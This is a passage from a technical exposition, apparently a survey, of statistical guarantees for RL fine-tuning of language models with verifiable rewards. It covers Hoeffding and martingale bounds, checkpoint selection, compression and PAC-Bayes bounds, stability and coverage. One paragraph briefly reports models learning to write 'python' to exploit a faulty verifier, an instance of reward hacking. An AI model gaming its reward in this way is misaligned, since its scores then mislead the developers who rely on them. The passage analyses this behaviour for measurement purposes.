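- The second term is the reward-shift error. MSE is the reward model's mean squared error on the data used to train it, and C measures how far the policy's prompts and answers have moved from those data. C² is the average, over the training data, of the squared ratio between the new and old probabilities.
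- The third term is the clipping error, the average amount that clipping removes from the log-ratio ℓ, times β. Here ℓ_τ is the clipped log-ratio.

The theorem requires C to be finite, so the reward model's training distribution must assign positive probability to everything the policy can produce. It also requires ℓ to have a finite average size. Only the sampling error shrinks as m and n grow.

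If the verifier is exact and there is no penalty, the MSE and β are both zero. Both extra terms vanish, the factor 1 + 2βτ becomes 1, and the theorem reduces to the two-step bound. Removing only the penalty would leave the reward error.

The reward-shift term can also bound the error from an imperfect verifier, if the MSE comes from an audit of the base model's answers. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts one kind of answer that makes up 1% of the base model's output, and makes no other mistakes. The MSE is then 0.01 and its square root is 0.1. If training raises the share of such answers to 25%, C is about 2.6 and the term bounds the error at 0.26, close to the actual error of 0.25. The models that learned to write "python" for a faulty verifier underwent a more extreme shift of this kind.

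### Choosing the clipping threshold

The threshold τ affects the bound in two ways. Raising it slightly widens the sampling term at a rate of 2βS, and reduces the clipping error at a rate of β times the share of rollouts that are still clipped. The bound is smallest where these rates are equal, so β cancels, and Tang and colleagues' rule is to choose τ so that

share of rollouts with |ℓ| > τ = 2S

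The rule clips about 12.7% of rollouts for 1,000 prompts with eight rollouts each, and about 6.6% for 8,000 prompts with one rollout each. When 2S is 1 or more, the rule sets τ to zero, which removes the penalty from the measured objective. With one rollout per prompt at 95% confidence, this happens when there are 35 or fewer prompts.

The rule assumes a fixed policy, the same limit in both directions and a log-ratio distribution without a spike at the threshold. Tang and colleagues suggest choosing τ from the observed log-ratios, but acknowledge that the theorem requires a τ chosen beforehand, so this version is a heuristic. The rule also minimises an upper bound based on worst-case ranges. If the log-ratios vary much less than ±τ allows, the bound overstates the sampling noise and the rule clips too many rollouts. The analysis concerns measuring a finished policy, so it does not directly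 show how to clip during training.

### How many rollouts to spend on each prompt

If every rollout takes the same compute and a developer has enough for mn = B rollouts, the two-step bound is proportional to √(n/B) + √(1/B), which is smallest at n = 1. The variance is also smallest at n = 1, because V_rollout/(mn) is constant when mn is fixed, and V_prompt/m falls as m rises. A second rollout on an old prompt reduces only the rollout error, but a rollout on a new prompt also reduces the prompt error.

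Costs are not always equal. A model first processes the prompt and stores the intermediate results, then reuses them for every answer to that prompt. Let c be the cost of processing a prompt divided by the cost of generating one answer. Tang and colleagues derive two rules, which treat n as a continuous number:

n* = max( 1, c^(2/3) ) from the two-step Hoeffding bound

n* ≈ max( 1, √( c · V_rollout / V_prompt ) ) from the variance formula

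The first rule can be used without knowing the pass rates, while the second requires at least a rough estimate of the two variances. With evenly spread pass rates, V_rollout/V_prompt is 2, so both rules give four rollouts when c = 8. For reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens in reply to a short question, c is usually well below 1, and both rules give one rollout.

That result assumes a free supply of new problems. If writing and checking a new problem takes the same resources as 200 rollouts, the same formulas give 34 and 20 rollouts per prompt. If the test set cannot grow, extra rollouts are the only way to reduce the error.

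An evaluation can use one rollout per prompt because it only averages rewards. GRPO training needs several because it computes the baseline from the group's rewards, and in a group of one the advantage would always be zero.

If the baseline is not computed from the training rollouts, one rollout per prompt can be better for training too. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) gave every prompt a fixed baseline computed from eight separate rollouts, then compared gradients from one rollout on each of B prompts with gradients from eight rollouts on each of B/8 prompts. Using eight rollouts per prompt consistently gave the noisier gradient, especially when the prompts came from several subjects. The comparison does not count the rollouts used for the baselines, which would cancel the saving in practice. The paper's proposed method avoids these extra rollouts by predicting the baseline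 from the model's internal states.

### Training on each prompt once

A training batch can serve as a held-out set for a policy that has not yet been trained on its prompts. Suppose a run uses each training prompt once, in random order. When a new batch arrives, the current policy depends on the earlier batches but not on this one, so the batch's average reward before the update is an unbiased estimate of J for that policy.

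The same reasoning applies to the gradient. With on-policy rollouts, a leave-one-out baseline and no division by the standard deviation, a group's expected gradient is ∇p(x) for its prompt. Averaged over new prompts from the source, this is

E_{x∼D}[ ∇p(x) ] = ∇J(π)

Each update then follows an unbiased but noisy estimate of the population objective's gradient. When the run repeatedly goes through a fixed training set, the same calculation gives ∇Ĵ_m, the gradient of the average pass rate on those prompts. Training on each prompt once does not remove the surrogate bias from stale rollouts, clipping or dividing by the standard deviation.

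The reward estimate is less fragile because it requires only that the sampling policy had not yet been trained on the prompts. It is valid for GRPO with any advantage formula if the average includes the groups that dynamic sampling would discard.

### A bound for the whole run

One batch of 16 prompts gives a very imprecise estimate, with a Hoeffding margin of 34 points. Averaging over the run helps, but Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, because the rewards in one batch influence the policy that answers the next, so rewards are not independent across batches.

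Number the prompts 1 to N in the order of training. Let Zᵢ be the average reward of the group for prompt i, and πᵢ the policy that produced the group. Given everything that happened before prompt i, the policy πᵢ is fixed and the prompt is a new draw, so the expected value of Zᵢ is J(πᵢ). The differences

Dᵢ = Zᵢ − J(πᵢ)

therefore have expected value zero given the past, whatever the past was. A running total of such differences is called a martingale.

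Hoeffding's proof needs only a small change. Independence was used in step 2 to split the expected value of a product into factors. Here the last factor can be handled first: given the past, D_N has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so the expected value of exp(λD_N) is at most exp(λ²/8). That bound is a constant, which comes out of the expected value and leaves a product of N − 1 factors. Repeating the step down to D₁ gives the same total as before. The result is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, and in its one-sided form it guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

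(1/N)·Σᵢ J(πᵢ) ≥ (1/N)·Σᵢ Zᵢ − √( log(1/δ) / (2N) )

For 800 batches of 16 prompts, N is 12,800 and the one-sided margin at 95% confidence is √(2.996/25,600), or about 1.1 percentage points. The two-sided margin is about 1.2 points. Neither margin depends on the number of rollouts per prompt or the size of the model.

This argument is much older than RLVR. In online learning theory, an algorithm receives examples one at a time, and researchers use its performance along the way to derive a guarantee for new examples. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) describes the average loss over such a pass as an unbiased estimate of expected risk, the counterpart of J for losses. A survey, *Online Learning* (2018), gives a high-probability version from 2004 with a margin of √(2·log(1/δ)/N). This is twice as wide as the margin above,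 or 2.2 points in the example, and corresponds to letting each difference range from −1 to 1.

### Why the final policy is not covered

The left-hand side of the bound is an average over the policies that answered a batch during the run. The final policy is not among them, because it comes from the last update. The policy just before it has a weight of 1/800 in the average. If that policy's J collapsed from 0.6 to 0, the average would fall by less than 0.001, so the bound could not reveal the collapse. Usually J rises during training and the final policy is better than the average, but the inequality does not guarantee this.

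*Online Learning* (2019), an introduction to the subject through convex optimisation, notes the same limitation and gives a standard remedy, which is to average the weights over the run. If the loss is a convex function of the weights, the loss at the averaged weights is at most the average of the losses, so the guarantee holds for this single solution. For rewards, the matching condition is concavity. The expected reward of a language model is not a concave function of its weights, so the remedy does not carry over.

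Picking one of the run's policies at random works only in the sense that the expected J of the pick equals the average over the run. The developer can also average over a shorter period chosen in advance. The last 100 batches contain 1,600 prompts, which gives a margin of 3.1 points for the average J of the last 100 policies. Picking the checkpoint with the highest reward would need an additional penalty, which the next section derives. The simplest way to bound J for the final policy itself is to hold out some prompts, and 1,000 unused prompts give a two-sided margin of 4.3 points.

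### What changes when prompts repeat

The proof of this kind of conversion in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) requires each set of weights to depend only on earlier draws. A second pass through the training set breaks that condition. When prompt xᵢ comes back, the policy has already trained on it, and the expected reward given the past is the pass rate on xᵢ, which may be far above J. The differences no longer average to zero, so the errors can add up instead of cancelling.

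Suppose the memorising policy starts with a pass rate of 0.4 on every problem and learns the answer to each of its 100 training problems the first time it trains on it. During the first pass, its expected reward and J both stay close to 0.4. In the second pass, every rollout earns 1, while J is 0.406. Over both passes, the average reward is about 0.70 and the average J about 0.40, a difference of 30 points. The formula with N = 200 would allow a difference of only 9 points, and further passes increase the actual difference.

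The bound still holds when prompts repeat by chance. A thousand independent draws from the two-digit multiplication generator include about 59 repeats, but each draw is still independent of the policy that answers it, and repeats are just as likely when users draw from the same source. The bound fails when the run reuses its own list, because the policy has already trained on those prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 1.6 passes over its questions in 10,400 steps, so the bound would cover only about the first 6,500 steps, even if the questions were independent draws from their source.

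## Why choosing the policy with the training prompts weakens the bound

A developer who has used every prompt for training can still score the final policy on those prompts and derive a guarantee. This guarantee is weaker than one from a held-out set, by an amount that depends on how many other policies training could have chosen.

### Where the fixed-policy proof breaks

The bound from Hoeffding's inequality requires the pass rates p(x₁), …, p(x_m) to be independent, with expected value J(π). If training used x₁, …, x_m to choose π, every pass rate depends on all the prompts through π, so the proof can no longer replace the expected value of a product with the product of expected values. The expected pass rate on a training prompt also no longer equals J. The policy that memorised 100 answers has a gap of 59.4 points, whereas the one-sided 95% margin for a fixed policy on 100 prompts is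 12.2 points.

For each fixed policy, the inequality allows a small share of unlucky training sets, on which the score overstates J by more than the margin. These sets differ between policies. If a policy has memorised the answers to 100 particular problems, any set made up mostly of those problems is unlucky for it, but a random draw from 10,000 problems almost never produces such a set. The inequality assumes that the policy is fixed before the set is drawn, whereas training uses the set to choose the policy and can therefore produce one for which that set is unlucky.

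If the developer samples new rollouts after training, the earlier margin for the rollout error still holds, so only the prompt error needs a new argument.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose a developer lists M policies before drawing any prompts. For each one, the chance that its score exceeds J by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is called the union bound. The chance that any policy on the list is off by t or more is therefore at most M·exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all M policies at once,

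Ĵ_{m,n}(π) − J(π) ≤ √( (log M + log(1/δ)) / (2m) )

Because this uniform guarantee covers the whole list, it covers whichever policy the developer picks, by whatever method.

If a training run saves 50 checkpoints and we score them on 500 validation prompts that the run did not use, the one-sided margin for a checkpoint chosen in advance is √(2.996/1,000), or 5.5 points. For the checkpoint with the highest validation score, it is √((3.912 + 2.996)/1,000), or 8.3 points. The margin grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, to 10.7 points for 5,000 and 13.0 for a million.

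Some of this weakening is unavoidable. If the 50 policies were unrelated and each solved half of the source, the selected policy's score would exceed its J by about 5.0 points on average. For large M and much larger m, this average excess approaches √(log M/(2m)), which is the bound without its confidence term. The union bound is looser than necessary for real checkpoints because they have much in common. It would allow a gap of 8.3 points even if all 50 policies were identical.

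The developer could instead choose a policy using 250 of the prompts and certify it with the other 250, which gives a margin of 7.7 points. At 95% confidence, this even split gives a smaller margin than using all 500 prompts for both steps whenever there are more than 20 candidates. But a choice based on 250 prompts is noisier.

The list must include every policy that the validation scores could have led to. Suppose the developer resumes training from the highest-scoring checkpoint and scores 50 more checkpoints on the same 500 prompts. Any of the first 50 could have scored highest, and each would have had its own 50 successors, so the list has 50 + 2,500 = 2,550 entries and the margin is 10.4 points.

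For the training prompts themselves, the list is far longer. A model with 4 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 64 billion possible settings. With 456,285 prompts, the size of the mathematics training set that Zhu and colleagues used, the penalty is

√( 64,000,000,000 × 0.693 / 912,570 ) ≈ 220

on a reward between 0 and 1. Bringing it down to 1 would take about 22 billion prompts.

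### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The union bound above gives each policy an equal share, δ/M, of the total failure probability. Any other division works too, as long as the developer fixes it before seeing the prompts and the shares add up to no more than δ. Let P(π) be non-negative numbers that sum to at most 1, and give policy π the share δ·P(π). Then, for all policies at once,

Ĵ_{m,n}(π) − J(π) ≤ √( (log(1/P(π)) + log(1/δ)) / (2m) )

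P is called a prior. In the checkpoint example, a developer who expects to choose the last checkpoint can assign it half of the failure probability and divide the rest equally among the other 49. The margin is then 6.1 points if the developer chooses the last checkpoint and 8.7 points otherwise. A badly chosen prior widens the bound but never invalidates it.

One way to build a prior is to choose a code that gives each policy its own string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If policy π has a string of K bits, the values 2^(−K) add up to at most 1 over all policies, so they can serve as P. Then log(1/P(π)) is K·log 2, and each bit of description length adds 0.693 to the numerator. (If the strings do not mark where they end, a developer has to pay for that as well. Zhu and colleagues add 2·log K, or about 18 for a string of 7,700 bits.)

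Under this scheme, a choice adds bits only if the decoder needs it. Zhu and colleagues compared ten ways of rounding their update and kept the one that gave the tightest bound, so they added 4 bits to identify it. Choosing among three learning rates added no bits, because the decoder does not need the learning rate and the bound already covers every update that the code can express.

### Putting the base model in the prior

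Encoding every weight of the 4-billion-weight model takes 64 billion bits. Most of those bits describe the base model, which existed before fine-tuning began, so the developer can build the base model into the decoder and encode only the update. The corresponding prior puts most of its probability on policies whose update from the base model has a short description.

Anything else fixed in advance also adds no bits to the description length. The decoder that Zhu and colleagues specify includes where the update attaches to the network and the seed that generates its random matrices. If they had tried 1,000 seeds and kept the best, specifying that seed would have taken another 10 bits.

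The base model must not depend on the training prompts, though. If its pre-training data included those problems and their answers, its score on them may exceed its J by far more than the margin, even before fine-tuning. This is a concern for the mathematics bound because the problems come from a collection published in 2024, and the base model, Qwen3.5-4B, dates from February 2026.

Even when a bound counts only the bits needed to describe the update, some updates take too many bits for the bound to be useful. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the base weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix, which greatly reduces the number of trained values. Zhu and colleagues found that even the smallest version of LoRA, with rank 1, gave vacuous bounds on the 4-billion-parameter model however coarsely they rounded the trained values. The compressed update they used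 for their mathematics bound takes 7,726 bits.

### The budget in bits per prompt

Ignoring the confidence term, a penalty of ε allows a description length of

K = 2mε² / log 2 ≈ 2.885 · ε² · m

A 10-point penalty therefore allows about 0.029 bits per training prompt. The table gives the total for three training-set sizes. One of them, 17,000 prompts, is the size of the smallest of the 13 open mathematics datasets that Huang and colleagues listed.

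| Penalty | Bits per prompt | 1,200 prompts | 17,000 prompts | 456,285 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.007 | 9 | 123 | 3,291 |
| 10 points | 0.029 | 35 | 490 | 13,166 |
| 20 points | 0.115 | 138 | 1,962 | 52,663 |
| 50 points | 0.721 | 866 | 12,263 | 329,141 |

At 95% confidence, the confidence term takes about 4 bits from each total. That hardly matters for the largest set, where 13,000 bits are enough for about 820 numbers of 16 bits each. With 1,200 prompts, the total for a 10-point penalty is enough for about two such numbers.

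These budgets are too small to memorise the answers. The product of two two-digit numbers takes about 13 bits to store, so a table of 1,000 products takes about 13,000 bits, while the 10-point budget for 1,000 prompts is 29 bits. If an update that small raises the training score a lot, most of the gain must come from something that works across many prompts.

With a single training prompt, the bound is vacuous for every update. The margin at 95% confidence is √(2.996/2) = 1.22 even for a description of zero bits, so even a perfect training score gives a lower limit below zero. An exact calculation helps little. One passing answer from a fixed policy implies that J is at least 5%, and each bit of description halves that figure, so a 10-bit update gets a lower limit of 0.005%. Later experiments show that training on one example can still raise held-out accuracy, but confirming that it did requires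 testing on other prompts.

### The PAC-Bayes form

Codes work for weights rounded to a finite set of values. Under a continuous prior, any exact setting of the weights has probability zero, so its penalty would be infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by covering a policy drawn at random from a distribution Q, which the developer may choose after seeing the data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Instead of log(1/P(π)), the penalty contains the KL divergence from the prior,

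KL(Q‖P) = E_{π∼Q} [ log( Q(π) / P(π) ) ]

Write Δ(π) for the prompt error Ĵ_m(π) − J(π). The proof has four steps:

1. For a fixed policy and any λ > 0, Hoeffding's argument gives E[exp(λΔ(π))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8m)) over random draws of the prompts.
2. The prior does not depend on the prompts, so the same limit holds after averaging over π drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of exp(λΔ(π)) under P is at most exp(λ²/(8m))/δ.
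3. For any Q, a change of measure gives E_Q[λΔ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(λΔ)]. Step 2 implies that policies with a large Δ have little prior probability, so a Q that concentrates on them has a large KL divergence.
4. Combining these, E_Q[Δ] ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8m). The best λ turns the right-hand side into √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

Step 2 does not involve Q, so the result holds for every Q at once. If Q puts all its probability on one policy π, KL(Q‖P) is log(1/P(π)), which equals log M for a uniform prior over M policies.

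Tang and colleagues use this argument in their data-dependent theorem. With an exact verifier and no penalty for leaving a reference policy, it reads, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ_{m,n}(Q) − J(Q)| ≤ √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(8/δ)) / (2m) ) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(8/δ)) / (2mn) )

where Ĵ_{m,n}(Q) and J(Q) are averages over policies drawn from Q. For the best of 50 checkpoints on 500 prompts with eight rollouts each, this gives 12.8 points. The simpler argument gave 8.3 because it was one-sided and handled prompts and rollouts in a single step. The KL divergence appears in the rollout term in case the developer chose the policy with the same rollouts, and new rollouts would make it unnecessary there. In the full theorem, the errors from a learned reward and from clipping become averages over Q and carry no KL penalty.

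Tang and colleagues' proof has a small gap at step 4. The guarantee in step 2 holds for one λ chosen before seeing the data, but the best λ depends on KL(Q‖P), which the developer learns only after choosing Q. A standard repair adds log(2√m) to the numerator. The term is 3.8 for 500 prompts and 7.2 for 456,285, which is negligible when the divergence is in the thousands. The union bound needs no such term, so the results for lists and codes are unaffected.

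With a continuous prior, the divergence grows as Q specifies the weights more precisely. Suppose that the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and Q has the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence is then 1.81, from the difference in spread alone. For 4 billion such weights it is about 7.2 billion, which gives a penalty of 89 with 456,285 prompts. Tang and colleagues derive a similar formula by modelling late training as random motion around an optimum. Their divergence also grows with the distance between the optimum and the centre of the prior.

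### The objection to uniform convergence

In learning theory, "uniform convergence" means that the largest gap in a whole class of candidates shrinks. In 2019, it was the basis of most attempts to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that the approach itself might be at fault.

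One experiment trained five-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, updating the weights after each image. As the number of training images m grew, the test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), while two published bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, ten times as many images cut the error by about 63% but make the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds depend on the size of the trained weights, which grew with the training set. The bounds scaled better with m when training used larger batches.

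Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a linear classifier with almost no errors on new data, for which every bound of this type is nearly vacuous. Each input has a few signal coordinates that reveal its label, +1 or −1, and D coordinates of pure noise, where D is much larger than m. Training takes one gradient step per example, so the noise weights end up as the sum of all the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label. Multiply the classifier's output by the true label, so that a positive result is correct. The signal always contributes 4, and the noise contributes as follows:

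| Input | Noise contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|
| New example | about 0, with standard deviation 32·√(m/D) | about 4 |
| Training example | about +32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | about −32 | about −28 |

If D is 1,000 times m, the standard deviation in the first row is about 1, and the classifier gets about 4 in 100,000 new examples wrong. But it misclassifies every training example whose noise has been reversed.

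The noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform guarantee may exclude a share δ of possible training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has its own reversed set, and excluding all of them would discard nearly every possible draw. The guarantee must therefore cover a classifier with a true error near 0 and a measured error of 1, so the guarantee's margin must be close to 1. This remains true if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces, all with tiny test errors. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a two-layer network trained on points from two spheres.

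In the example, the measured score is far too low, whereas a developer worries about one that is too high. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover purely one-sided bounds, but they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their settings. Letting the bound take a different value for each classifier does not help either. They leave open whether uniform convergence works with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, and suggest other tools, including algorithmic stability.

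These results are compatible with an older theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for a classification problem to be learnable. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability is a requirement on the problem as a whole, so uniform convergence can still fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

### Replies from stand-ins and compression

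Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the bound can be applied to a simpler stand-in for the trained model. (They call it a surrogate, which has nothing to do with the surrogate objective L.) For a trained policy π̂ and a stand-in π̃, their decomposition becomes

Ĵ_m(π̂) − J(π̂) = [Ĵ_m(π̂) − Ĵ_m(π̃)] + [Ĵ_m(π̃) − J(π̃)] + [J(π̃) − J(π̂)]

Uniform convergence bounds the middle bracket if the stand-in comes from a small enough class. The first bracket is a difference between two training scores, so a developer can measure it. The last bracket is harder to measure because it compares the two policies on the whole source.

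In the linear example, the natural stand-in is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. The last bracket is then tiny because the noise weights rarely change the answer on a new input. A direct calculation about the noise shows this without uniform convergence, as in the first row of the table. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence does not bound this bracket. They apply the same approach to linear regression with more features than data points, where the stand-in is the model that training would have produced from labels without noise. Bounding the last bracket for a language model would need a separate argument.

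Compression bounds avoid the last bracket because people use the stand-in policy itself. Zhu and colleagues compress the update, score the compressed policy on training prompts and bound that same policy's J. The penalty depends on the description length of the chosen update, so it can be small even if most possible updates would take billions of bits to describe.

Nagarajan and Kolter anticipated part of this reply, noting that a good bound on the classifier without noise weights does not fully explain why the original classifier does well. Similarly, in RLVR, a bound on a 7,726-bit update does not explain the performance of the much larger LoRA update from which Zhu and colleagues distilled it. A developer who wants a guarantee can deploy the compressed policy without explaining why the larger update performs well.

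### What a vacuous bound implies

No generalisation gap can exceed 1, so a bound of 220 holds for every policy and is not evidence of overfitting. The linear classifier has a nearly vacuous bound but a test error of almost zero. The policy that memorised 100 answers has a large gap, and its bound would also be vacuous if its description had to include those answers.

Comparing two vacuous bounds is also unsafe. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the networks with the larger bounds had the smaller test errors.

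A vacuous result shows that this prior, code and number of prompts cannot certify the policy, but another code might. Suppose an update changes all 4 billion weights, but a single 16-bit number determines every change. With 456,285 prompts, a code that lists the weights one by one gives a penalty of 220, while a code fixed in advance that stores only that number gives a penalty of about 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. When no short description exists, the developer can still use held-out prompts, whose margin does not depend on how many bits the update takes.

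## Bounds from stability and from coverage

The penalties derived so far grow with the number of policies that training could have produced. Stability and coverage analyses instead use information about the training process. Stability analysis, which Nagarajan and Kolter suggested as an alternative to uniform convergence, bounds how much the trained policy can depend on any single prompt. Coverage analysis starts from what the policy can sample, because training cannot reinforce a correct answer that never appears in the rollouts.

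### Replacing one training prompt

Suppose a developer trains twice with the same method, on lists S and S′ of m prompts that differ in one entry. Write p_S(x) for the pass rate on prompt x after training on S. The method has uniform stability γ if

|p_S(x) − p_S′(x)| ≤ γ

for every prompt x and every such pair of lists.

To see why a small γ implies a small average gap, draw m training prompts and one spare prompt, x′, independently from the source. Let Sᵢ be the list with xᵢ replaced by x′. The policy trained on Sᵢ did not use xᵢ, so xᵢ is a held-out prompt for it, and its expected pass rate there equals its expected J. The lists S and Sᵢ have the same distribution, so their policies have the same expected J. Hence

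E[Ĵ_m − J] = (1/m) · Σᵢ E[ p_S(xᵢ) − p_Sᵢ(xᵢ) ] ≤ γ

The expected prompt error is therefore the average gain in pass rate on a prompt when the policy trains on it instead of on another prompt from the source. For the policy that memorises 100 of 10,000 problems, swapping out a problem lowers its pass rate from 1 to 0.4, except in the 1% of cases where the problem is still on the list by chance. The average gain is 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, which is the gap found earlier. A method that learned long multiplication from almost any list would have a tiny average gain, however many weights the model has.

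The uniform stability constant γ measures the worst case, so it can be much larger than the gap. When a developer keeps the best of 20 policies, the average gain and the gap are both 0.09. But if two policies are nearly tied, swapping one problem can change which policy is selected, and the new one may fail a problem that the old one always solves, so γ is 1.

### Stability in a linear model

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, bound γ for an objective that subtracts β times the KL divergence from a reference policy from the expected reward. They assume that d fixed features φ(x, y) describe each answer, and that the reward is a weighted sum of these features with weights θ*. The policy has weights θ on the same features:

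π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y))

Training computes the expected reward and the KL term exactly on each training prompt, so the only sampling is of prompts. Dividing the reward by β sets the KL coefficient to 1, and the gradient of the training objective is then

V_S(θ) · (θ* − θ)

where V_S(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features over the policy's answers, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient is zero at θ* whichever prompts are on the list, and θ* maximises both the training objective and its population counterpart. Two runs on different lists therefore head for the same solution, and they can disagree only in directions that their prompts do not reveal. To limit those directions, Li and colleagues assume "feature coverage": every answer's feature vector lies within a distance of order 1/m of the space spanned by V_S. (This concerns features and is separate from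 the coverage of correct answers.)

Their stability bounds lead to the following limits on the generalisation gap after T steps, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Training method | Bound on the gap | Steps needed to match 1/√m |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | m^(−1/2) | – |
| Gradient ascent on all prompts | T^(−1/4) + m^(−1/2) | m² |
| Stochastic gradient ascent, one prompt per step | T^(−1/8) + m^(−1/2) | m⁴ |

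The same rates hold for the shortfall from the best achievable objective. With 1,000 prompts, the last column gives a million steps for gradient ascent and a trillion for stochastic gradient ascent. After 10,400 steps, the length of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, T^(−1/8) is still 0.31, and halving it would take 256 times as many steps.

These bounds tighten with more training steps, whereas older stability bounds for non-concave objectives loosen with every step. The difference comes from the shared solution θ*, because a smaller gradient means that θ is closer to θ* in the directions the prompts cover. Longer training has the opposite effect on a policy that can memorise, because it may learn a particular answer on any extra pass.

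The bounds also need a positive KL coefficient β. The reward is divided by β, so as β shrinks, θ* has a larger norm and the optimal policy becomes more concentrated. This reduces the variance of the features, which increases the bound's constant because the variance is in its denominator. Suppose the only feature is the 0/1 reward and the reference policy has a pass rate of 0.25 on every prompt. At β = 1, the optimal pass rate is 0.475 and the inverse of the variance is about 4. At β = 0.1, the pass rate is 0.9999 and the inverse variance is about 7,300. DAPO has no KL penalty, so these bounds do not apply to it.

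### How well the assumptions fit RLVR

The assumption of a linear reward is hard to defend when the reward comes from a verifier, because a single set of weights on fixed features would have to separate right from wrong answers to every problem. A model with such features would already contain most of a verifier, and training would only have to find the weights.

Feature coverage rules out memorisation from the start. A lookup table needs a separate feature for each pair of problem and answer, so the features of a new problem lie entirely outside the span of the training prompts' features. Li and colleagues also state the assumption for any training set. Taken literally, this includes a set that repeats one prompt m times. Such a set spans the same space however large m is, so the features of every single prompt would have to span every direction. Assuming coverage only for typical training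 sets would be more plausible, but uniform stability is a condition on all training sets.

The analysis uses exact expectations, so it leaves out rollout noise, clipping and division by the standard deviation, all of which affect GRPO. The theorems for gradient ascent also apply to the step with the smallest training gradient, while developers usually keep the last checkpoint or the one with the highest score. Li and colleagues tested the rates in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions and found the predicted dependence on m. The simulated problems satisfied the theorems' assumptions, so the results support the derivation but don't show that it applies to language models.

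### Correct answers missing from the sample

A policy can have a small generalisation gap and still be bad. For example, a policy that fails every training problem and every new problem has a gap of zero and perfect stability. Whether training can improve such a policy depends on coverage, the probability that the sampling policy assigns to correct answers. At a pass rate of 0.01, there is a 53% chance that 64 rollouts contain no correct answer.

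Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, work out the cost of missing answers when training uses a fixed sample. They start from the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The BOLT method samples n answers per prompt once, before training, and estimates Z(x) from them. It then fine-tunes the model on these stored answers, weighting each by exp(r/β) divided by the estimated Z(x). With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this gives π*.

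With a finite sample, a policy that can produce only the stored answers S_n loses at least

β · log( 1 / π*(S_n | x) )

of the KL-regularised objective on that prompt. For a pass rate of 0.01 and 64 stored answers, the choice of β has these effects:

| β | Pass rate of π* | Minimum loss if all 64 answers are wrong | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.03 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
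| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.54 | 0.6 |

The last column divides 64 by the average squared weight, because a few heavily weighted answers give a noisier estimate than many equal ones. Lowering β makes the target policy better but harder to estimate. It does not make a correct answer more likely to appear among the 64. If all 64 answers fail, each gets a weight of 1 and BOLT trains the model to imitate them, whereas GRPO gets no reward signal.

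Shu and colleagues treat missing coverage as something that more optimisation on a fixed objective cannot repair, because extra passes through the stored data can only redistribute probability among the stored answers. This is strictly true only of a policy restricted to those answers. A language model shares its weights across prompts, so it could learn multiplication from problems it solved and then solve one where all 64 attempts had failed.

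The formula also counts exact texts instead of solutions. A 1,000-token answer with an average log-probability per token of log 0.9 has a total probability of about e^(−105). Even if all 64 stored answers were correct and equally probable, the minimum loss at β = 0.1 would be about 9.7, because the policy could only repeat those 64 texts word for word. The figures in the table avoid this problem by grouping answers into right and wrong.

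### The chain of errors

For an unrestricted model, Shu and colleagues bound the shortfall from π* by

β · κ · ( F + 2Δ_gen + 2Δ_norm + ε_opt )

Here κ is at least 1 and converts the error that fine-tuning minimises, KL(π*‖π), into the one that determines the objective, KL(π‖π*). The conversion works only if the fitted policy is already close to π*. The other terms have separate causes, and the price of missing answers comes on top:

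| Error | Where it enters | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sampling | Δ_gen, as 1/√m | More prompts |
| Rollout sampling | Δ_gen, as 1/√(mn) | More prompts or more rollouts |
| Normaliser | Δ_norm, as √(log m / n) | More rollouts per prompt, or a larger β |
| Model class | F, the distance from π* to the closest policy the model can represent | A more flexible model |
| Optimisation | ε_opt | More training steps |
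| Coverage | β·log(1/(1 − τ)), where τ is the share of π* outside the stored answers | New answers |

Δ_gen also contains terms for the complexity of the model class, which play the same role as description length in the earlier bounds. More prompts do not reduce the normaliser error, because each prompt needs its own estimate of Z(x). The constant in the normaliser error includes the factor exp(1/β) − 1, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the bound is useless for a sharp target with a realistic number of rollouts.

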